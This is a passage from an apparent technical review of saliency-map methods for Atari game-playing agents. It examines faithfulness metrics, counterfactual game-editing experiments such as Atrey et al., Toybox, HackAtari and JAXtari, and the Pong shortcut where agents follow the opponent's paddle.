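α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means the same order for every image, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value that Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48, and without the edge detector it was 0.37. A good average over a whole set of images therefore says little about the map of any particular image, and claims about Atari agents usually rest on a few frames. Tomsett and colleagues stress that their results come from a single network and show only that such scores can be unreliable.

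The edge detector's success matters for Atari too. In a game with a black background, a map that marked every bright pixel would restore all the objects within a few steps of a black-replacement test, so it could score well for any agent. Huber and colleagues compared their methods only with random maps, which are easier to beat.

Huber and colleagues followed a suggestion from Tomsett and colleagues and chose the version of the test whose scores varied least from frame to frame. Dividing the Q-values by their original size reduced the standard deviation from 5–10 to 1–2. But dividing by numbers larger than 1 shrinks any spread, so this doesn't make the test more accurate. Another version, which forced each curve to run from 0 to 1, gave standard deviations of up to 165 for the advantage. Huber and colleagues think this happened because their agents sometimes valued a completely black or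 random frame more highly than the real one.

That is a sign of how far the test frames are from what the network saw in training. Picard and colleagues measured the problem in image classifiers, using 11 kinds of replacement. Insertion ranked the methods more consistently than deletion did, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data. Insertion starts with such an image, so it gives higher scores to maps that quickly make the picture look normal again. Its consistency is therefore not a reason to trust it, and of the two tests, Huber and colleagues used only insertion.

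An unsuitable replacement can also hide real differences. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran deletion tests, in which a lower score is better, on a network that classifies breast scans. With black replacement, the saliency methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358 and a random map scored 0.355. When the team instead blocked the network from using the removed patches, all but one of the methods scored between 0.336 and 0.417, the remaining method did a little worse, and the random map scored 0.512. The random-replacement test might likewise be the reason no method beat random maps in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Poolpol and colleagues could block patches because their network was a transformer, which processes an image patch by patch. A DQN's convolutional network has no equivalent way to block parts of an image.

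### Scores that disagree or mislead

Even with the perfect replacement, sensible tests can give conflicting results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this for three common measures. One checks whether the highlighted features alone are enough to keep the output high, and another checks whether the output falls without them.

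Pong can illustrate the conflict. Suppose a Q-value gets 2 points if either the ball or the computer's paddle is visible, and 1 more if the agent's own paddle is visible, for a total of 3. The ball alone gives 2 and the agent's paddle alone gives 1, so the first measure favours a map that highlights the ball. Removing the ball leaves the total at 3, because the computer's paddle is still visible. Removing the agent's paddle lowers it to 2, so the second measure favours a map that highlights the agent's paddle. Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers have to justify their choice of measure by the purpose of the explanation.

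Researchers often combine measures instead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several and reporting where they disagree. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-colour and blurred replacements. Averaging gives a single ranking but can hide differences that matter. In Ms. Pac-Man, the average of the two Q-value scores is 1.81 for occlusion with black patches and 1.65 for occlusion with grey ones. The two methods look almost equally good, although each does well only where the other fails. Comparing games raises a similar problem when the replacement changes with the game, as in the insertion and deletion tests of *Why the Agent Made that Decision*.

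A high score is also weaker evidence when someone has optimised the maps to get it. Møller and colleagues trained a second network to maximise the insertion area of the maps it produced for photographs. These maps beat those of other methods on average and passed the randomisation test. They may well be good, but their insertion scores aren't independent evidence of that. Huber and colleagues' comparison has the same problem on a smaller scale, because they tuned each method on the test they then used to compare the methods.

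Zhang and McMillan (2025) show in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* how such optimisation can go wrong. They adjusted maps of photographs directly to raise the insertion score and got the highest scores of any method they tested, but the maps were noisy and broken up. To find out why these maps scored so well, they switched off the classifier's internal features that had contributed most to its original answer for each photograph, one after another, until the probability of that answer had fallen by more than half. They then reran the insertion test with those features still off. In their convolutional networks, the optimised maps kept about 79% to 82% of their scores.

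Given only the restored pixels, the network therefore reached the right answer largely through features it had not relied on when given the whole photograph. Zhang and McMillan conclude that a high insertion score is necessary for a map to be faithful, but not sufficient. Their check requires access to the network's internal features, which researchers who train their own Atari agents have. Huber and colleagues didn't include such a check, so their benchmark can't show whether the agents computed Q-values for partly restored frames from the same features they use for complete ones.

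## Do explanations read off the maps survive changes to the game?

The scrambling and insertion tests compare a saliency map with the network's output. Most people who look at a map also use it to explain what the agent has learned, and neither test checks those explanations. Atrey and colleagues (ICLR 2020) tested such explanations by changing the game. For example, if a Breakout agent has learned to recognise tunnels, its map should still be bright on a tunnel that has been moved to another part of the wall.

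The researchers trained one agent for Breakout and one for Amidar, both with A2C for 40 million steps, and made gradient, blur and object maps for each. They watched episodes with the maps, noted behaviour that was unusual or already well known, and used these observations to form three explanations to test. They measured an object's salience by averaging the map over a small rectangle around it.

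### Three claims that could turn out false

Atrey and colleagues put each explanation into their standard form of concept, representation and behaviour:

| Game | Salient concept | What the agent has learned | Resulting behaviour | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Bricks | To identify a partly finished tunnel | Moves the paddle to hit the ball there | Saliency |
| Amidar | Displayed score | To use the score as a guide to the board | Follows similar paths in each game | Saliency and reward |
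| Amidar | Enemy | To identify enemies close to it | Avoids collisions | Saliency and distance |

Only the score test measured behaviour, and it used the reward rather than the agent's path. The tunnel and enemy tests can count against a claim about what the agent has learned, but they can't show whether it aims at tunnels or avoids enemies.

A trained network's weights are fixed, so any concepts it has learned stay the same in every frame. If an object is salient because of a learned concept, it should stay about equally salient wherever that concept still applies. A large change in saliency in these tests is therefore evidence against the explanation. Steady saliency is weaker evidence for it, because a method that highlighted every sharp edge would also produce steady saliency.

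### Which changes make a fair test

The argument works only if the change to the game leaves the concept alone. Atrey and colleagues sort changes to an image into three classes:

| Class | Pixels change | Game state changes | Concept changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Yes | No | No | Adding noise that people can't see but that alters the network's output |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | Yes | No | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
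| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moving the player to a new position |

Whether a change to the game is a fair test of an explanation depends on the concept being tested. Sliding the Breakout wall sideways preserves the tunnel, so it is a fair test of whether the agent recognises tunnels. But it also changes the distance from the paddle to the tunnel, and therefore the shot the agent needs. This makes the change fat-handed (it alters more than intended) as a test of how the agent lines up its shot. Reflecting the wall, the ball and the paddle together is fairer because it preserves the distances between them.

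Atrey and colleagues made these changes in Toybox, where a program can export the game state as structured text, change an entry such as the position of a brick, and resume play. Tosch and colleagues could write each of their own experiments in fewer than 200 lines of code, plus the code for loading the agents. Toybox is also faster than the standard environment, running Breakout at about 230,000 frames per second rather than 52,000. To compare Toybox's imitations of the games with the originals, Tosch and colleagues trained 30 agents on each version of each game, using three algorithms with ten random starting points each.

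One of their experiments shows that an agent can cope with an edited game, so a failure after an edit is informative. They launched the Breakout ball in 72 different directions, most of which the PPO agent had not seen at the start of a training game. The agent could score from nearly all of them, though its results varied a lot. It scored nothing when the ball started out horizontally, because such a ball never comes down. With vertical launches, it sometimes kept bouncing the ball straight up and down from the centre of the paddle.

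### Moving the tunnel

Atrey and colleagues started from a Breakout frame whose blur map was bright on a tunnel. They first reflected only the bricks, which put the tunnel on the other side of the wall. Then they reflected the bricks, ball and paddle together. The same pattern of saliency did not appear around the tunnel's new position in either case.

They also slid the wall sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, its distance from the tunnel might have explained this, so they repeated the test with the ball and paddle at the far left. The results still weren't symmetrical. They show the results in pictures without saliency scores, so it is hard to judge how large the changes were.

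They conclude that neither the presence of the tunnel nor its position relative to the ball and paddle caused the bright patch. That goes a little too far. The test shows that a tunnel isn't enough to produce the patch, but the patch may still have depended on there being a gap at that particular spot. Filling the gap with bricks and changing nothing else would have tested this.

The blur method itself is probably not the cause. Suppose a network treats left and right alike, so that mirroring a frame swaps its logits for moving left and right and leaves the logits for Breakout's other two actions unchanged. Blurring the mirrored spot in the mirrored frame gives the mirror image of the original blurred frame, so the same two logits swap there too. The blur method scores each spot by adding up the squared changes in the logits, and the swap doesn't change that sum. The map of the mirrored frame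 would therefore be the mirror image of the original map.

The actual map was not a mirror image of the original, so the network must have treated the two scenes differently. Some of the difference could have come from parts of the input that weren't mirrored. The score display stayed where it was, and unless the earlier frames in the stack were mirrored too, the ball would have seemed to jump across the screen. But the network would probably treat left and right differently anyway, because nothing in the usual training makes it symmetrical and the layers after the convolutions have separate weights for each part of the screen. What it learns about a tunnel on the right may therefore not carry over to one on the left.

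The agent's habits make this worse, because an agent that always opens its tunnel in the same place sees few tunnels anywhere else. *ToyBox: Better Atari Environments for Testing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) tested two PPO agents. One had 10 million steps of training and mostly hit the ball towards the right, whatever the arrangement of the bricks. The other had 50 million steps and favoured the centre column in the same way. The second agent averaged 777 out of a possible 864, so an agent can have a strong positional habit and still score highly.

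In this case, the map was probably right and the explanation wrong. The claim that the agent recognises tunnels failed the test, but the agent may still be responding to a gap at this spot.

### Changing the score

In Amidar, the player's figure was almost always salient. More surprisingly, the displayed score was often just as salient. Earlier work had left open whether agents whose saliency maps highlight the score use it at all. Atrey and colleagues suggest that their agent might have learned that a rising score goes with more reward, or that it might have memorised which action to take at each score, because Amidar plays out the same way each time.

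They altered the score in four ways. They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, changed it to a random number between 1 and 200 at the same intervals, fixed it for the whole game at a number between 0 and 200, or started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 points at every step. They averaged the results over 50 runs of 1,000 steps.

All four changes affected the total reward, usually because the agent died early. Atrey and colleagues single out the resets and the random numbers, which made the score jump around, as the changes that damaged play. Under all four changes, the saliency of the score followed nearly the same curve as in a normal game. They conclude that saliency doesn't determine behaviour, since similar maps accompanied different results.

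This is weaker evidence against the maps than it seems. The agent behaved differently when the score changed, so the map had correctly highlighted something the agent relied on. A blur map shows how much a region affects the output but not in which direction. Suppose an agent has two actions, whose logits are 3 and 1 at one score and 1 and 3 at another. If blurring the score gives logits of 2 and 2 in both cases, the score's saliency is ½(1² + 1²) = 1 each time, although the agent prefers opposite actions. A faithful map of an agent that constantly relies on the score would therefore look much the same whatever the score was.

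The experiment counts against the idea that the agent chooses its moves from the score alone. Such an agent should fail badly when the score is fixed, because it would keep choosing the same move, but the two jumping scores did the clearest damage.

It is less certain that the agent was using the score as a guide, because an unfamiliar screen might have disrupted its play. A score of 0 with half the board covered can't occur in a normal game. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested agents in states like this, which differ only slightly from normal play but can't be reached by any sequence of actions. They used a DQN with several later improvements, playing their own editable version of Amidar. In one example, marking one stretch of the grid as already covered cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, although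 it left the agent with less to do. When they filled in up to four stretches, or started the player somewhere else, the agent mostly stood still and often died without covering any new ground.

Witty and colleagues also compared activity in the network's last hidden layer with the layer's activity during training. The agent did worst in the states furthest from anything it had seen. So even though editing the game state produces a screen that the game can draw, the network can't always handle it. A control would have helped the score experiment, such as changing a similar number of pixels in a part of the screen that shouldn't matter.

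### What the score correlations show

Atrey and colleagues also checked whether changes in saliency went along with changes in reward. For each step, they took the difference between the altered game and the original one in both quantities, then computed the correlation between the two differences. These are the correlations, with p-values in brackets:

| Change to the score | Object map | Blur map | Gradient map |
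|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 | 0.274 (10⁻¹⁸) | −0.10 (0.002) | 0.149 (2 × 10⁻⁶) |
| Random | 0.142 (7 × 10⁻⁶) | −0.02 (0.49) | 0.281 (10⁻¹⁹) |
| Fixed | 0.041 (0.20) | −0.02 (0.44) | 0.286 (3 × 10⁻²⁰) |
| Falling from 3,000 | 0.119 (0.0002) | −0.09 (0.007) | 0.261 (5 × 10⁻¹⁷) |

In the main text, Atrey and colleagues write that the object-map correlations, which range from 0.041 to 0.274, are insignificant for all but one of the four changes. In their table, however, three of the four are significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and only the one for the fixed score is not. Across all three maps, nine of the 12 correlations are significant.

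The correlations are still small. The largest, 0.286, means that one quantity accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. The p-values are also much too low. They match what the standard formula gives for 1,000 independent observations, but these were 1,000 successive steps, and each step is very similar to the one before. If two series each have a correlation of ρ between one step and the next, a common approximation for the number of independent observations that n steps are worth is

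n(1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²)

If the autocorrelation ρ is 0.95, 1,000 steps carry only about as much information as 51 independent observations. That value is a guess, but not an extreme one for a slowly changing game. The p-value for the largest object-map correlation then rises from 10⁻¹⁸ to about 0.05, and the other three correlations are clearly not significant. The statement in the text contradicts the table but may be more accurate.

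Early deaths are also a problem. When an agent died before step 1,000, Atrey and colleagues carried its last reward forward and set its saliency to zero, so each early death moved both quantities away from their values in the original game at once. This could create a correlation even if saliency and reward were unrelated while the agent was alive.

### Moving the enemies

Enemies in Amidar seemed more salient when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. To check this, Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames from one game and correlated each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. They then moved enemies that were salient at the time, some closer to the player and some further away, and measured their saliency again. If the explanation is right, saliency should fall as distance grows, giving negative correlations:

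| Enemy | Object map, normal play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, normal play | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.030 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

(For enemy 2 in normal play, the paper prints −0.298 with a p-value of 0.35. With 1,000 frames, that p-value fits a correlation of about −0.030, so the decimal point has probably slipped.)

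Atrey and colleagues report no correlation between saliency and distance for any kind of map. That is roughly true of the object map, though enemy 4 was clearly more salient when it was close and enemy 3 was slightly less salient. But for the blur map, saliency in normal play is negatively correlated with distance for all five enemies, with p-values of about 10⁻⁹ or lower. These p-values have the same weakness as those for the score, and distance accounts for only 4% to 10% of the variation in saliency. Still, the correlations all have the same sign, so the impression that nearby enemies are brighter was probably correct for this map.

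When the researchers moved the enemies, the link mostly disappeared. For enemies 2 to 5, no correlation differs significantly from zero. Judging from the p-values, there were only about 110 to 160 measurements for each of these enemies, so the tests may have missed small effects. But they should have detected correlations as strong as those in normal play for at least some of these enemies.

A likely reason is that distance and saliency both change over the course of a game. Tosch and colleagues mention that the enemies start far from the player and close in later. If the whole map also gets brighter as the game goes on, nearby enemies will tend to look brighter even if the network ignores distance. Unlike watching the game, moving an enemy within a single frame holds the time constant, which removes this effect.

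Enemy 1 may be an exception. Its blur saliency still fell with distance when the researchers moved it (p = 0.01), about seven times as steeply as in normal play. It was the most salient enemy and had the most measurements, roughly 400. One p-value of 0.01 among five tests isn't strong evidence, but the original explanation could still hold for this enemy.

The gradient map's results are inconclusive. In normal play, its correlations ranged from −0.055 to −0.145. For every moved enemy, the table lists the slope, correlation and p-value as 0. Those numbers can't all be right, because a correlation of exactly 0 has a p-value of 1. The measurements may all have been identical, which would leave the correlation undefined, or the analysis may have failed. It would be safer to treat the data as missing than to take the zeros as a sign that distance has no effect on saliency, as Atrey and colleagues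 do.

A correlation can also miss the kind of response that matters most in this game. An agent might ignore enemies until they are about to touch the player. Suppose distances are spread evenly over their range and an enemy is salient only in the nearest 1% of that range. Saliency then depends entirely on distance, but the correlation is only −0.17, and any noise would bring it closer to zero. Comparing the saliency of very close enemies with that of all others would have been a better test.

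### A wrong map or a wrong reading?

When an explanation fails one of these tests, the map may have misrepresented the network, or it may have been accurate and people read too much into it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* doesn't separate these two possibilities, and a better saliency method would help only with the first.

In 2026, Maier and colleagues built a software copy of the Atari console that gives a clear example of a wrong map. In Space Invaders, pushing the joystick to the right moves the player's cannon to the right, but the gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was zero everywhere, as if the joystick had no effect on the picture. We can be sure this map was wrong because the console's workings are fully known. The gradient was zero because the game stores the cannon's column as a whole number, so a very small change in the joystick signal doesn't move the cannon.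 When they replaced the whole number with a smooth approximation, the map highlighted only the cannon.

Nobody knows a trained agent's workings in that way, but its behaviour can help show where the fault lies. If an agent doesn't respond to how close the enemies are, a map in which distance makes no difference is correct. Tosch and colleagues had already tested an A2C agent in Toybox's version of Amidar. They tested it against enemies that followed their usual fixed loops and enemies that moved in three other ways, including turning at random at each junction. They also tried starting the enemies close to the player.

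The agent did surprisingly well in the close starts, but Tosch and colleagues noticed that it was using the jump button, which lets the player get past enemies. When they took the button away, the agent scored about as well as before against enemies on the usual loops but died quickly against all the others. They infer that such agents may have memorised the enemies' paths instead of learning to avoid enemies. Some of the other enemies were also harder to escape, particularly those that chased the player on sight, but that hardly applies to enemies that wander at random.

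This agent was probably not the one Atrey and colleagues used, but the algorithm and the game were the same. If their agent had also memorised the loops, it had little reason to respond to its distance from enemies, and the flat results for moved enemies were accurate. The mistake was to assume that an agent that rarely hits enemies must be watching out for them.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution (2020)* describes this kind of mistake in general terms, for explanations that highlight part of a network's input. It distinguishes causal attribution, which traces the events that led to a decision, from social attribution, which assigns an intention to whoever made it. People make social attributions automatically, even about artificial systems. A blur map can at best support a causal statement, such as that blurring a particular patch changes the output. "Aims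 at the tunnel" and "avoids enemies" are statements about intentions, so they can be false even when the map is perfectly accurate.

### How strong is the case for "exploratory"?

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are best used to suggest ideas for experiments, not as explanations. Huber and colleagues object that both the ideas and the tests depended on inspecting maps by eye. This criticism is fair for the Breakout test, whose results are pictures, but less fair for the Amidar tests, which used average saliency, reward and distance. However, the Amidar enemy test still checks an explanation based on one map against further maps made with the same method. If that method were unfaithful to the network, the further maps would be no more reliable than the first. A test of behaviour avoids this problem because it doesn't need a map.

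The score experiment is the best argument for using saliency maps as an exploratory tool. Few people would have guessed that an Amidar agent depends on the score display. The maps highlighted the display, and changing the score then showed that it mattered to the agent's play. The maps alone weren't enough, because the brightness of the score display didn't show what the agent was using the score for.

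The paper's broader claim, that maps "cannot be trusted to reflect causal relationships" between concepts and behaviour, is based on three explanations and two agents. Atrey and colleagues call their choice of agent arbitrary and stress that their subject is the method of testing. Other agents might have given different results. Witty and colleagues found that an Amidar agent that began each training game with 50 random actions got nearly twice as much reward in the altered games as one trained in the usual way. Such an agent might also respond more consistently to a tunnel or an enemy in a new place, and explanations based on its maps might hold more often.

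Later papers tend to cite the result without these limits. In 2026, Maier and colleagues summarised it as showing that popular explanations of Atari agents are often unfalsifiable and "do not hold up". The claim about unfalsifiability comes from the survey of published claims, while "do not hold up" comes from the three experiments, only one of which, on tunnels, tested an explanation that was already popular. Beylier and colleagues were more constructive in 2025. They accept that researchers have used saliency maps of agents mainly to explore, and they offer their object-by-object profiles as a more systematic tool.

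## What do changes to the game reveal that the maps miss?

A saliency map can be accurate and still not show how the agent uses what the map highlights. The clearest known example comes from Pong, where agents that easily beat the computer seem to position their paddle by following the computer's paddle instead of the ball. The maps of these agents looked sensible. Researchers found the problem by reading the decision rules of a more transparent agent and then changing the game.

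### The Pong shortcut

The computer's paddle follows the ball, so the paddle's height is a good predictor of the ball's height. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996.

With a correlation of r, a fraction √(1 − r²) of the spread remains unexplained, which is about 0.09 here. If the ball's height varies evenly over the 156 pixels that the agent's paddle can cover, its standard deviation is about 45 pixels. Someone who estimated the ball's height from the computer's paddle would then typically be wrong by about 4 pixels. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels high, so it could return most balls without using the ball's height at all. (A random player loses nearly every point. The computer misses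 more often against a strong agent, so the correlation is probably somewhat lower in those games.)

Delfosse and colleagues came across the shortcut while testing their Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots), which work in stages that a person can follow. A SCoBot starts with a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, which the researchers took from the console's memory. It computes relations from this list, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and chooses an action using only these named quantities. A small network learns to make the choice through PPO, and another algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the quantities.

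In the Pong frame they examined, the tree's action depended mostly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and little on the ball. They suggest that the ball is the less reliable cue because it flickers on the screen.

They then checked whether ordinary agents had the same weakness. They used PPO to train standard networks on stacks of four frames, from three random starting points. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the computer's, so it runs from −21 to 21. In normal play, the standard agents averaged 16.4 and the SCoBots 17.2. When they hid the computer's paddle but let it keep playing, both fell to the level of random play, about −20.7. DQN agents dropped by a similar amount.

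In another version, the computer's paddle returns the ball and then freezes until the agent hits the ball back. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) report that PPO agents' scores fell from 16.0 in normal Pong to −12.6 in this version.

None of this was visible in the maps. For both PPO and DQN agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a good strategy would use. The SCoBots paper calls them "importance maps" and does not name the method used to make them, but mentions that they agree with the gradient-based maps of Weitkamp and colleagues. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the result casts doubt on how faithful and detailed such maps are. The result justifies the doubt about detail, but it is weaker evidence that the maps were unfaithful, because they highlighted the computer's paddle and the agents did depend on it.

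To correct the SCoBot, the researchers removed the computer's paddle from its list of objects and left out features such as colour, which shouldn't matter in Pong. The corrected agent scored 17.5 in normal Pong and could play when that paddle was invisible. Hiding the paddle didn't change the agent's input, because the paddle was no longer on its list. The score in normal Pong is more informative, because it shows that an agent can play well without using the computer's paddle. A standard network has no list of objects to edit, but changing the reward also worked for SCoBots. Those that earned extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball didn't rely on the computer's paddle.

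### Two agents with the same map

A saliency map can't expose this shortcut because it could highlight both the ball and the computer's paddle for two agents that use them differently. For example, hypothetical agent A moves to the height of the ball and uses the computer's paddle only to decide where to aim. Agent B moves to the height of the computer's paddle and uses the ball only to decide when to move.

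Suppose the ball is approaching at a height of 100 pixels, the computer's paddle is also at 100, and the agent's own paddle is at 80. Both agents should go up, and both give "up" a logit of 3. Covering any of the three objects removes something each agent needs, so suppose it lowers this logit to 1 and leaves the other logits unchanged. The blur method's formula then gives ½(3 − 1)² = 2 for each object for both agents, so their maps are identical.

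The agents still behave differently when the two heights no longer match:

| Situation | Ball | Computer's paddle | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal play | 100 | 100 | Goes up to 100 | Goes up to 100 |
| Paddle hidden | 100 | Not visible | "Up" logit falls to 1 | "Up" logit falls to 1 |
| Paddle frozen | 100 | 60 | Goes up to 100 | Goes down to 60 |

Covering an object shows that the agent uses it, but not what for. Hiding the computer's paddle inside the game has the same drawback, because it disturbs both agents. Freezing the paddle keeps every object on the screen and makes the two strategies produce opposite results.

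The example also suggests that the agent's paddle position would be a better measurement than the score. A researcher could freeze the computer's paddle at several heights and record where the agent moves its own. An agent like B should match each height. If freezing the paddle merely disrupted the agent's play, there would be no reason to expect this match.

The same experiment would help explain why the saliency map for Greydanus and colleagues' A3C agent was dark on the ball as it approached. If that agent remembers the ball's path, freezing the computer's paddle shouldn't affect where the agent moves its own paddle.

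### Editing the console's memory

Unlike Toybox, which imitates three games, HackAtari runs the original games and overwrites parts of the console's memory during play. Earlier projects had worked out what many of the bytes stand for. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, bytes 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black.

Finding the right byte can take some care. Pong stores the height of the computer's paddle in both byte 21 and byte 50, but only changing byte 21 moves the paddle. The game doesn't use the new value in byte 50 and overwrites it at the next step. To freeze the paddle, HackAtari compares the ball's position in successive steps and keeps writing the paddle's old height back into memory as long as the ball is heading for the agent.

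HackAtari can apply a change at every step or only when a game begins, and it can also change the rewards. It can't alter anything that the game doesn't keep in memory, such as the fixed positions of the ladders in Kangaroo. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) avoid this limit by rewriting 45 games from scratch, so that researchers can edit the rules as well as the state. A rewritten game may differ from the original in small ways, such as the timing of collisions. The team checked the rewritten games against the originals by playing them side by side and comparing how PPO agents learned.

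Some of these changes could test old claims based on saliency maps. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2018 that their Enduro agent recognised dawn from the colours of the scenery. JAXtari has settings that keep the scenery at dawn or at night, which is close to what a test of that claim would require.

### Seventeen games and 128 people

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used HackAtari to find out whether other games had similar problems. They tested agents on 17 games, using six training algorithms: DQN, three later versions of it (MDQN, C51 and i-DQN), and the actor-critic methods PPO and IMPALA. C51 agents were available for only 12 of the games. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games and were not retrained on the altered ones. There were 30 variations according to the main text,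 but 32 according to a caption and the list in the appendix.

Most of the variations should make a game easier for people, or at least no harder. The researchers measured the change in performance as

PC = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

where M is the agent's score in the original game and R is the score of random play, and M′ and R′ are the same scores in the altered game. A value of 0 means no change, and −100% means that the agent does no better than random play. Subtracting the random scores corrects for changes that make points easier or harder to come by for everyone.

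These are the results for Pong with the frozen paddle. The last column applies the formula to the rounded scores:

| Player | Normal Pong | Paddle frozen | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

Five of the six algorithms produced agents that failed badly, so the shortcut isn't limited to PPO. But agents don't always learn it. IMPALA's performance dropped little, and two kinds of PPO agent that saw only masks marking the objects, with the background removed, still scored 12.

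The percentages don't show that, although they improved, people still lost by about 12 points, which isn't much better than the PPO agents' −15. The study shows that people cope with the change better than the agents do, but not that they play frozen Pong well.

Here are the scores for some other games, before and after the change:

| Change to the game | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
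| Boxing: player's figure turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
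| Space Invaders: shields move 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

IMPALA held up best among the agents that learn from ordinary pixels. Its average performance across the games stayed above the level of expert human players even after the changes, but it lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. The SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, at 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of those 15 games.

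It is hard to say why IMPALA did better. Blüml and colleagues point to its larger network and its training method. According to the main text, all the other agents used the standard DQN network, but according to the appendix, the PPO agents used a network like IMPALA's. If the appendix is right, the network can't explain the difference between PPO and IMPALA.

The agents sometimes scored higher after a change. In Star Gunner, making the flying enemies stand still raised IMPALA's score from about 167,000 to 878,000 and DQN's from about 59,000 to 235,000, although PPO's fell. Such gains are exceptions. In 2026, Delfosse and colleagues tested PPO agents on altered versions of 15 JAXtari games and also found that performance fell under most of the changes, including simplifications. Those agents all used one algorithm and had trained for only 10 million steps.

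### Is it reliance or an unfamiliar screen?

An agent might fail in an altered game because the screen looks unlike anything in its training, rather than because it was using the feature that changed. Under the usual definition of reliance, the agent relies on the paddle if freezing the paddle changes what the agent does, even if the strange scene simply confuses it. The more specific claim about Pong is that the agent takes the height of the computer's paddle as its target.

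There is good evidence that unfamiliarity alone can ruin an agent's play. One HackAtari variation changes the colours in River Raid, where the player flies a jet along a river. A random player scored 1,534 before the change and 1,476 after it, so the game was no harder. PPO agents fell from 16,186 to 368, and the other four algorithms tested on this game also ended up far below random play. PPO agents that saw only object masks kept nearly all of their scores. The standard agents' drop in score doesn't show that they had been using the river's colour to steer.

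In their Amidar study, Witty and colleagues also compared the unreachable game states with ones that an agent could reach but normally doesn't. They created the reachable states by letting the agent take over partway through a game played by a person or another agent, or by making it take 10 or 20 random actions. Games ended sooner in the unreachable states, and the agent's estimates of future reward were less accurate. In normal play, the errors in these estimates were small and about evenly split between too high and too low, but in all the altered conditions the agent expected too much reward.

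An inflated value estimate could therefore be a warning that an altered game has taken an agent outside the range where its output means much. It wouldn't be proof, because an agent that steers by the computer's paddle would probably also be too optimistic when the paddle freezes, expecting to return balls that it is about to miss.

### How well do the replies work?

Blüml and colleagues answer the objection mainly by using simplified games. They argue that if an agent fails at something easier than what it trained on, greater difficulty can't be the reason. That's true, but an easier game can still look unfamiliar to the agent, as when a Freeway agent faces a road full of motionless cars, which it never saw in training.

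A more careful version of this reply is to train new agents on the altered game. Delfosse and colleagues did this in the HackAtari experiments, using PPO and 10 million frames. The columns show where the agents trained and where the researchers tested them:

| Change to the game | Original, original | Original, altered | Altered, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: computer's paddle freezes | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
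| Boxing: player has only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Freeway: all cars black | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

The frozen version of Pong is clearly learnable from the screen, so the score of −12.6 reflects what the original agents had learned. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, by contrast, even agents trained on the altered game scored nothing. The player in Kangaroo is meant to climb to her captive joey but can earn many points by punching monkeys on the way. Without monkeys, an agent that has learned only to punch has nothing to hit, and a new agent may never climb far enough to earn its first point. The zero shows that the agents hadn't learned to climb, but not that they had been using the monkeys as a cue for something else.

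Witty and colleagues used the same control. Agents they trained on altered versions of Amidar earned between 74% and 94% of the normal reward in four of the five conditions. In the fifth, which removed some of the enemies, even the agent trained for it earned only 14%, so a low score there is weak evidence of what the original agent had learned.

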